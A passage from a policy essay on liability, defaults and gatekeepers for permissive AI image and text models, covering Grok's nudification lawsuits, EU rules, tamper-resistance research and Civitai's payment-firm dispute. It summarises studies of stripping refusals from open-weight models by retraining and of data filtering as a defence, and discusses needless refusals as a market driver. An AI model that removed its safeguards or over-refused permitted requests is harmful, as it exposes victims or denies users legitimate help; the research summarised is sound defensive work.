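Advertising the absence of a safeguard makes a seller's intent easier to prove, because the advert can show that the seller knew about the gap, expected customers to want it and chose to profit from it. In January 2026, a group of state attorneys general noted that xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness "as a selling point" (Michigan Attorney General, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports a similar complaint from California officials, who said the company had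 used "spicy mode" as a marketing tool.

The obvious response is to stop advertising and leave the product unchanged. Suppose three companies sell the same image generator, which has no consent check. One promises that it is safe, which exposes the company to a deception claim. Another advertises that it will undress anyone, which is strong evidence of inducement. The third describes it as a photo editor and leaves customers to discover what else it can do. The third company has the best defence to both claims, although its product is just as dangerous.

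A company that stays quiet about a missing safeguard will lose some potential customers, who won't find out that the product refuses less. Plaintiffs can also demand the company's emails once a case is under way, so a large company that discusses the missing safeguard internally may leave plenty of evidence. A lone seller with no colleagues won't leave much, and forum users can tell others about the product for free.

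Liability for advertising would probably reduce casual demand, because fewer people would come across the product by chance. To make the product itself safer, a law has to penalize sellers for leaving out the safeguard, whatever they say about it.

### Bans aimed at the tool

Minnesota tried to reverse the incentive with a ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that 197 legislators voted for it and one voted against. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), a company can owe $500,000 each time someone unlawfully accesses or downloads an altered image. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

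xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it is so broad that it could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire. One of its examples was a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Critics of xAI have raised similar concerns. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) says that there were "real problems" with the law because it was not narrowly tailored. The objection has some force, since a company facing a $500,000 penalty per image may block harmless pictures to be safe.

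A federal judge refused in September to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", mainly because xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI gave notice that it would appeal (MPR News, 2026), and a federal appeals court put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

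Minnesota's AI nudification law seems to have influenced xAI while it was in force. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company changed Grok there before the September ruling. This is one company and one state, but it suggests that a large operator will change its product when the possible penalty is high enough, even while it challenges the law.

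Other rules reach different parts of the problem:

| Law | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that fail to remove them | Doesn't ban making or supplying a tool |
| California's AB 621 | Operators of deepfake pornography services, and those who knowingly help them | Aimed at services, so a general image model is harder to reach |
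| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Makers and suppliers of tools designed for nudification or child abuse images | Depends on the tool's design or adaptation |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Providers of AI systems that are meant to make such images or lack reasonable safeguards against them | Covers systems, which may exclude bare weights |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers realistic AI fakes as well as real images, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours. But it defines an intimate image mainly by nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside it. It also applies after someone has published an image, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate and never posts it hasn't broken the Act, although other laws on child abuse images may apply.

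The EU's ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, comes closest to a duty to include a safeguard. A provider can break the ban by offering an image system without reasonable measures against non-consensual intimate images, even if it never advertised the system for making them. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, it is the lower of the two.

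Bans of this kind suit nudification tools because the forbidden output is fairly easy to define. A ban on "uncensored" text models would be much harder to draft and defend because these models also have many lawful uses.

### Who can be found, can pay and could have prevented the harm

Liability works well only if it falls on someone who can be found, can pay and could have prevented the harm. With Grok, one company trains the model, runs it and collects the money, but with open-weight models, different people do these things.

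| Party | Can a victim find it? | Can it pay? | Could it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Usually | Partly, through training data and stronger safeguards |
| Modifier | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, unless others would have altered the model anyway |
| Repackager | Sometimes | Rarely | Slightly, because someone else can make copies |
| Host | Yes | Often | Only by removing its own copies |
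| Application | Often, if it takes payments | Sometimes | Yes, with a filter or consent check |
| User | Sometimes, with police help | Rarely | Yes |

Developers are attractive defendants because they are well known and have money. In July 2026, the plaintiffs in the children's class action added Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that an app on one perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" (Michigan Public, 2026). Stability AI didn't run that app and couldn't have blocked the request.

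The plaintiffs' stronger argument is their allegation, reported by CyberScoop, that Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse material. If that is true, the company could have reduced the risk by cleaning the data before release, without having to control anyone's copy afterwards. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the app used this model and that clean data would have made a difference.

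Those who modify a model are more directly responsible when it fails to refuse a request, but suing them is rarely worthwhile. A repackager that converts thousands of models without examining them is less to blame, and a host can delete only its own copies.

The application's operator is often the best target for liability. It chooses the model, can add a filter, and sees the requests if it runs the service itself. Customers' payments also help investigators identify the seller. None of this applies if the application is free code that runs entirely on the user's computer.

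Users bear the most blame for deliberate abuse, and a hosted service can help identify them. xAI says that it made 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation reports in 2026, and that they led to at least 244 arrests. But Dupré reports that the clearing house found more than 90% of xAI's referrals unusable because they lacked key information. Running a model at home generates no such reports, so police would have to find the images some other way.

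### EU rules for developers and modifiers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A seller therefore can't excuse a dangerous product merely by telling customers it is uncensored, because the people at risk include strangers who never saw the warning.

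The directive covers only some kinds of harm, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. A woman who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after someone circulates a fake nude of her might have a claim, but the invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. A phishing victim who loses only money would have to rely on another law.

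Free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt. This would protect a hobbyist who uploads a model with modified safeguards under an open licence and earns nothing from it. A company that builds that model into a paid app is not exempt and can be liable for the model's defects. A developer such as Alibaba, which gives away weights and sells related services, may also struggle to show that its release was non-commercial.

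Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the liability of a manufacturer. Removing a model's refusals seems to qualify, because it changes how the model behaves and increases the risk. But where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, the directive's definition excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its original risk assessment. OpenAI foresaw in its model card for gpt-oss that people would remove the model's refusals. On a literal reading of the definition, that could help a commercial modifier argue that its change wasn't "substantial".

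The AI Act has a separate test for people who modify general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Further training on 10 million tokens would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. A modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it, far more than it takes to weaken a model's refusals.

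Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem by itself. For most general-purpose models, the provider's duties concern documentation and copyright. The stricter duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Someone who modifies a small model could therefore count as its provider and still have no duty to keep its refusals. Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, although the compute test reasonably spares people who make harmless adjustments.

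### A large firm, a small service and an anonymous uploader

A seller gains by leaving out a safeguard when the extra profit exceeds the expected damages plus any losses that gatekeepers impose. The same law can therefore affect sellers very differently.

Suppose a large company gains 500,000 subscribers by leaving out a consent check and makes $60 on each, for an extra profit of $30 million. Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*, reports that Oregon wants the company to give up the profits it made from Grok's image tool. That remedy alone can't deter a company unless losing is certain. With a 50% chance of losing, the company expects to give back $15 million and keep $15 million. If losing also carried a $30 million penalty, the expected cost would rise to $30 million, equal to the full gain.

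How a court counts violations could decide whether the penalty gets that high. Popular AI gives the maximum for each wilful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon asks the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. If the court found 50 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1.25 million, or about 4% of the company's gain. The maximum would reach $30 million if the court found 1,200 violations, perhaps by counting each affected consumer, while 60 images would be enough to reach that amount under Minnesota's law.

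SpaceX can afford large penalties. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million for possible losses from litigation, only part of which was for complaints about Grok. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX expected to go public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion and warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations. For a firm of that size, a court order or the loss of a market may matter more than damages.

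A small paid service might earn an extra $40,000 a year and have $100,000 in assets. Since it can lose only $100,000 however large the penalty is, the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 40% to deter it. If a court order would also cost the owner two future years of extra profit, the total loss would be $180,000 and the threshold would fall to 22%. An owner who could reopen the next week under another name would lose little of that future profit.

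Requiring small services to carry insurance could help, since insurers would have a reason to check their safeguards before covering them. But the requirement would mainly reach services that already obey the law.

In the earlier example, liability would deter an anonymous uploader with $20,000 and a reward worth $500 only if the chance of having to pay was at least 2.5%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a victim can identify the uploader, a 30% chance that the uploader lives where a court can reach them, and a 30% chance that the victim can prove this particular model caused the harm. The combined chance is 1.8%, which is too low even if the victim always sues and wins. Many victims wouldn't sue, because the case could easily cost more than the $20,000 they might recover.

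Prosecutors can threaten people who have no money, but they still have to find them. Liability is therefore most promising against companies that keep a service running and take payments, and weakest against someone who uploads a file once and disappears.

### Would broad liability chill open releases?

If the people who can pay are mostly developers and hosts, one response is to make them liable for what others do with their models. The main objection is that this would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for the harm to others without being rewarded for the benefits to others, which can be large. Suppose an open-weight model earns its developer $1 million, gives outside researchers and businesses $20 million in benefits, and causes $2 million in harm. Society gains $19 million from the release, but a developer who has to pay for all the harm loses $1 million.

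California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had altered cheaply. Many supporters of open models objected that a developer can't control what strangers do with its weights. But if the original developer isn't responsible for cheap modifications, and the modifier is anonymous or has no money, victims may have no one to collect damages from.

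One reply is to make developers liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. In the example, the developer could release the model without being liable for any remaining harm, provided it had taken the precautions a court would expect. The allegation that Stability AI knowingly used contaminated training data fits this approach, because the company could have avoided using that data. The approach would not support a claim based only on someone later altering the weights.

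Fault-based liability still leaves developers uncertain about what a court will consider reasonable, and a small laboratory may be unable to afford a lawsuit even if it would win. Clear standards could reduce that risk. A law could protect developers who test how easily others can remove their safeguards and who exclude abusive images from their training data, while holding anyone who sells access to a model responsible for the service's filters. Some victims of misused free copies would then receive no compensation. Making developers liable for that misuse would give them more reason to seek safeguards that survive modification, but until such safeguards work well, developers could most reliably avoid liability by keeping their weights private.

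## What changes when safeguards are the default and hard to remove

Anonymous uploaders are rarely held liable, so making permissive products harder to build or find may be more effective than relying on liability. Developers decide what information a model contains and which requests it refuses when first downloaded, while hosts and registries decide which model people see first. Both choices are defaults because they apply unless the user changes something. But a safeguard built into the weights is included in every copy, while a host's choices affect only the people who use that host.

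### Why refusal is a weak default in open weights

Trained refusal limits people who run a model as its developer published it, but it is a weak default because the training changes how the model responds while leaving most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, relays the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Removing the wrapper doesn't require teaching the model anything new.

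*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI test in which all 21 open-weight models failed. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, and counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were, and every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama with extra defences, most of them designed to resist tampering.

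Researchers have been working on defences against harmful retraining for several years. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands of harmful examples, but the best ones last only several hundred steps when other teams test them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Some developers now assume that people will remove their models' refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before it released the weights. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did, so the company proceeded with the release. This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses, but a dangerous model could still pass if an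 equally dangerous one is already available.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a bomb isn't much help to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. They measured the effect with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

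Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restored many of them, which lowered the share removed in that stage to 5%. The keyword and classifier steps together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

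O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on the biology questions when they weren't shown the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training could withstand.

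That is still a small amount of computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost about $50. The data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology texts they used for retraining came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and really dangerous text might be harder to put together. Nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

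The gap in knowledge also survives ordinary changes to the model. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models' biology scores stayed the same, while a defence added after training quickly stopped working. Someone who modifies a model's safeguards for role-play has little reason to pay for data on pathogens, so the altered model and its repackaged copies would probably inherit the gap.

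However, one person who restores the filtered knowledge to a model can publish the modified version, and everyone else can download it for free. Someone could also choose a comparable model whose developer never filtered the data. Filtering therefore protects the public best when all developers of the most capable open-weight models do it.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up some of what it doesn't know. An added defence reduced this problem, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both retraining and a passage containing the answer. They also note that their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and that a different method of tampering might have worked better.

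### Newer filters and cheap reversals

Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After they hid the medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced its performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

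*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filters out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
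|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning here means trying to erase the knowledge after training. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much text after suppression during training as after filtering alone, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for that size. But the 2.09 million tokens needed is only about as much text as 17 novels, or 0.01% of what the model was trained on. On medical exam questions, the model with filtered tokens had caught up with the suppressed one by the end of the retraining.

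These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models' knowledge of specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi instead tested how well much smaller models predicted ordinary medical articles. Learning the style and vocabulary of medical writing probably takes much less text than learning the facts.

The results for biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which are useful for designing medicines. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80 or less.

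Undoing the filtering took more resources in larger models, so filtering may last longer in them. But the missing data came from a standard protein database, so in this field it may be easier to obtain than O'Brien and colleagues hope. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. On this evidence, filtering alone is a poor justification for releasing a dangerous protein model.

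### What is still unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and several concern filtering. One is that its results depend on the details. Filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance*, but another team found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The reason is hard to work out because developers publish so little about their filtering. EleutherAI, the research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, says in its summary of the study that no developer that reports filtering for safety has described its method, how much data it removed or how much difference this made.

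Another problem is that filters miss some documents, which can then teach the model what the developer wanted to leave out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Filters also have to work in many languages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model, which works better than filtering when documents are wrongly labelled.

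Testing has also lagged. When Casper and colleagues published their list in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release. Thinking Machines has since done this with Inkling. Without such tests, a developer can advertise a safeguard that looks strong only because nobody has seriously tried to remove it.

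### Which products missing knowledge could affect

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. An insult requires no specialised facts, so there is little to remove from the training data. The researchers tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data.

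Most products in this market rely on ordinary abilities. A model that can write a polite business email can also write a phishing email, and one that can write a novel can write an erotic or violent scene. For malware, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate what attackers need to know from what defenders need to know. Biological and chemical weapons are the most promising target for filtering, because the necessary facts are specialised and most customers would not miss them.

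Image generators that undress people in photographs also rely mainly on ordinary abilities, such as depicting bodies and preserving faces. A developer could leave all nudity out of the training data, but this would make the model less useful to artists and wouldn't prevent bikini pictures like the ones Grok made. Someone could also train the missing ability back in, much as uploaders have trained models on photographs of celebrities. Leaving out images of child sexual abuse is easier to justify because no legitimate customer needs them, although a model might still develop harmful abilities from the remaining data.

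The earlier two-provider example shows that filtering would change the market little. The permissive provider gained 5.3 percentage points by answering risky requests. Suppose a tenth of the risky requests need knowledge its model lacks, which lowers the quality of its answers to them from 1 to −1. Its share of those requests falls from 80% to 35%, but its overall gain falls only to about 4.9 points. Filtering could prevent some of the worst harm while the seller of an "uncensored" model keeps nearly all of its customers.

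### What people see first

A host can keep a permissive model available but make it less convenient to get. It could require users to sign in or prove their age, rank altered models lower in search results, or list the original model first. Determined users would get past these measures, but some who were only curious would give up or take the first model they saw.

Suppose that 1,000 people visit the page of a safety-modified model, and 20 of them are determined to get it. If a sign-in page puts off 30% of the others and an age check puts off half of the others who remain, 363 people still download the model. In this invented example, downloads fall by 64%, but all 20 determined users still get the model. Barriers like these therefore prevent some harms better than others. They could prevent many cases in which a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate on impulse, but they would hardly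 delay someone planning an attack over several months.

The evidence on how friction affects AI use is indirect. New altered models, applications built on them and requests for Grok to undress women all increased when the steps involved became easier. Publicity and better technology also contributed, and none of these cases shows how much use would fall if a host made those steps harder.

A host could test whether the order of search results affects which models people download. When people search for a popular model by name, it could show half of them the original first and the other half an altered version first, then compare the downloads. The order would probably matter less to someone who searches for "uncensored", because that person has already decided what they want. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had more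 than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. A host could use those tags to rank the models lower, but the people who altered the models could then remove the tags, which would also make the models harder to find.

Defaults may influence application developers most, because a developer's choice of model applies to everyone who uses the product. Many of the applications in 10a Labs' data were general chatbots or document-processing tools, which could often run just as well on an unaltered model. If the registry suggested an unaltered model first, some developers would probably use it without thinking about refusals.

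Access restrictions can also protect the data someone would need to undo a model's data filtering. The creators of the biology texts used in *Deep Ignorance* share them only with people who register, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. If finding suitable data is the main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge, these restrictions could be more effective than a sign-in page on the model itself.

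These measures have drawbacks for legitimate users. Sign-in and age checks create a record of who downloaded a model, which may put off people who run models at home for privacy. They can also drive users to hosts without these checks.

### Fewer needless refusals

People are less likely to replace a default that rarely gets in their way. In Pasch's data, about 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts that a moderation tool didn't flag. If the same were true of the risky requests in the two-provider example, and the strict provider answered that 70%, the permissive provider's gain would fall from 5.3 points to 1.6. The real effect would be smaller if the tool missed many harmful prompts, but fixing over-blocking could still take away far more of the permissive provider's customers than filtering would.

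It would also change who those customers are. The novelist with the murder scene would have no reason to leave the mainstream product, so the people still looking for a model that refuses nothing would more often want something harmful. A seller would then find it harder to argue that it mainly serves people whom other companies refuse for no good reason.

The biology benchmark discussed earlier suggests that a developer can reduce needless refusals without answering more clearly dangerous requests. Grok 4.20 refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet their scores imply that both refused all of the clearly dangerous ones. Apart from the harmless prompts, Claude's extra caution made a difference only on the dual-use ones. However, the benchmark has few clearly dangerous prompts. It also compares models from two different companies, so it doesn't show that either company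 improved over time. Another study found that OpenAI's models became less likely to refuse medical questions between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show whether they also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

Even a careful developer can find it difficult to tell the two kinds of request apart. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model should help with the first request and decline the second, although both concern the same subject and the developer can't see either.

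Filtering training data might make refusals more accurate. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily recognise a subject it has never seen. But their filtered models had trouble telling one medical specialty from another, so this approach may not work when a harmless question and a dangerous one belong to the same field.

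Some professionals need knowledge that data filtering removes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental method that stores each category of such knowledge in a separate module, which the developer can delete after training. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model. A developer could publish the weights with the virology module deleted and offer the full version to approved laboratories on its own servers. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products, and says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate cleanly.

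## Hosts, app stores, payment firms and community norms

Developers and hosts have little reason to adopt safer defaults if permissive products earn them more. A gatekeeper such as an app store or payment firm can change that by cutting off a seller's customers or income, without having to prove that the seller broke any law. A payment firm can close an account within days, much faster than a lawsuit, which can take years.

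The earlier condition for when leaving out a safeguard is profitable weights damages by the chance of having to pay them. A cut-off is almost certain once the gatekeeper has decided on it, and it can affect the seller's whole business, including the harmless part. Suppose a site makes $3 million a year in profit, 40% of it from adult images, and half its customers would stop paying if they couldn't use cards. Refusing a payment firm's demand to remove the images would cost the site $1.5 million a year, and obeying would cost $1.2 million, so it would do better to obey. If adult images brought in 60% of the profit, obeying would cost $1.8 million and the site would do better to give up cards.

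App stores have similar power over apps. The threat of removal may be one reason the developer of the outfit app described earlier tightened its checks so quickly.

### Civitai and its payment firms

Civitai, the host where Hawkins and colleagues counted celebrity models, is the best-documented case. Before 2025 it accepted models of real people and models of specific sex acts, but banned nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reports that users evaded this rule by downloading both kinds of model and using them together elsewhere.

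Civitai also encouraged people to make models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes its leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that users could offer a reward for a model of a particular person, using a virtual currency sold for real money. At least one reward was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

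According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the site in January 2025 to remove all "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise adult) material or lose the ability to take payments. That spring, Civitai made the narrower changes described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopping creators from earning money from images of real people. The processor left anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May.

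The day before, Civitai had banned all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban to celebrities, influencers and private individuals in any context, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law that week, and the EU's AI Act. But it also called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said those partners needed it in place within the week. 404 Media had been reporting on abuse of these models since 2023, so the payment firms probably determined the ban's timing.

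The example above may help explain why Civitai gave up models of real people but kept adult content. Models of real people made up about 15% of the 221,304 that Wagner and Cetinic surveyed, and adult content may have been a much larger part of the business. During an earlier dispute, one user claimed that 90% of the site was NSFW, while the chief executive said that less than 20% was "PG-13 or above", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. If adult content brought in a similar share of income to the chief executive's figure, removing it would have been cheaper than losing half the customers. However, Civitai expected a new card processor within a month, so it may have underestimated the cost of refusing.

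### Where the models and customers went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers had organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. The true share that survived is probably higher than this one in ten, because the reporter could find only copies that the volunteers had catalogued. The deletions still made many models harder to get. One volunteer told the reporter that thousands could not be saved, and a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained about the removals.

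Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied displacement on a larger scale. Counting copies separately, they identified 23,947 image models on eight hosts, all advertised for purposes that at least one major host restricts. Three-quarters were for sexual or nude images and only 935 were for deepfakes of real people, so the study provides more evidence about adult content than about the ban on depicting real people.

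Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, an archive site with no content policy added a batch of models from Civitai that makes up nearly half of the study's models dated to April. This looks more like copying than a migration, as Wang and colleagues call it. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so creators as a group didn't abandon the site.

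By May 2026, 997 of the archive's 8,318 models, or 12%, had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. The share of deleted models that survived can't be calculated from these data, because they leave out deleted models that nobody archived. The archive also depends on Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files that Wang and colleagues traced to that site. Most of the pages holding these files had no description, which makes them harder for moderators to notice, but Hugging Face could review that many accounts.

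Many users and creators moved from Civitai to a rival host, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 because of pressure from payment processors. Moving to another host doesn't help for long if both hosts face the same demands from payment firms.

The number of people buying Civitai's virtual currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. This probably overstates the effect of losing card payments. Before the cut-off, Civitai (2025) encouraged customers to buy a year's membership or a large supply of credits, so some had no need to buy more in September. Others may have left because of the new content rules. Thousands of people used the substitutes Civitai offered, such as cryptocurrency and gift cards.

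In October, Civitai launched a separate site without adult content that accepts cards through the payment firm Stripe. The original site kept its adult content and took other forms of payment. Users could no longer spend free credits on adult images, and Civitai said this would also deter people who used free credits to test its safety systems. The split weakens the payment firms' leverage because, as long as they treat the two sites separately, adult content no longer puts the card income from ordinary images at risk.

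### How hosts apply their rules

In Wang and colleagues' study, all seven image-model hosts with published policies restrict deepfakes of real people. Deciding which models break these rules and removing them is harder than writing the rules.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code, but a model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that was labelled in its name as being for "offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered another version with its refusals removed, though users had to accept conditions to download it. Other models marketed for cyberattacks also stayed online, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders can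 avoid removal by choosing a blander one.

Hugging Face also bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but it had no explicit ban on models of real people when 404 Media investigated. Such models can also make harmless pictures, so whether they break the rule is open to argument. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some of the models copied from Civitai stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

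Hugging Face can't filter what people do with a downloaded file, but it could require filters on image tools that run on its own cloud service. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes an audit of these tools by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Seven of the nine most popular tools undressed a woman in a picture when testers plainly asked them to, and only 3% of the audited tools had any moderation.

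GitHub mostly hosts code, so a rule about model files would have little effect there. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used models from their study, but only six stored the model files. They judged 15 of the projects to be designed for harmful services. 10a Labs' figure for text applications was far higher, at 411, but it came from an unchecked classifier. The projects in both studies were publicly available, so GitHub was evidently not removing all such projects.

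10a Labs found that Ollama, the one-command registry mentioned earlier, offers one family of safety-modified models by default.

### Licences that restrict use

Developers can also prohibit certain uses in a model's licence. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video generators and found that five had licences mentioning non-consensual intimate images. These terms seem to make little difference to users. Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan accounted for most of the search results in the adult Reddit communities the researchers studied. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits such images in two sections, while Wan's doesn't mention them. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models.

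A licence matters more to a company that runs the model in public. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models to make sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove the core models from its own image generator a day earlier to comply. The change of terms was enough to make a large host act, but it did not affect copies on home computers. Smaller sites may care less about licences, since some unrestricted chat sites ignored bans on commercial use.

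### Freedom to modify and responsibility for harm

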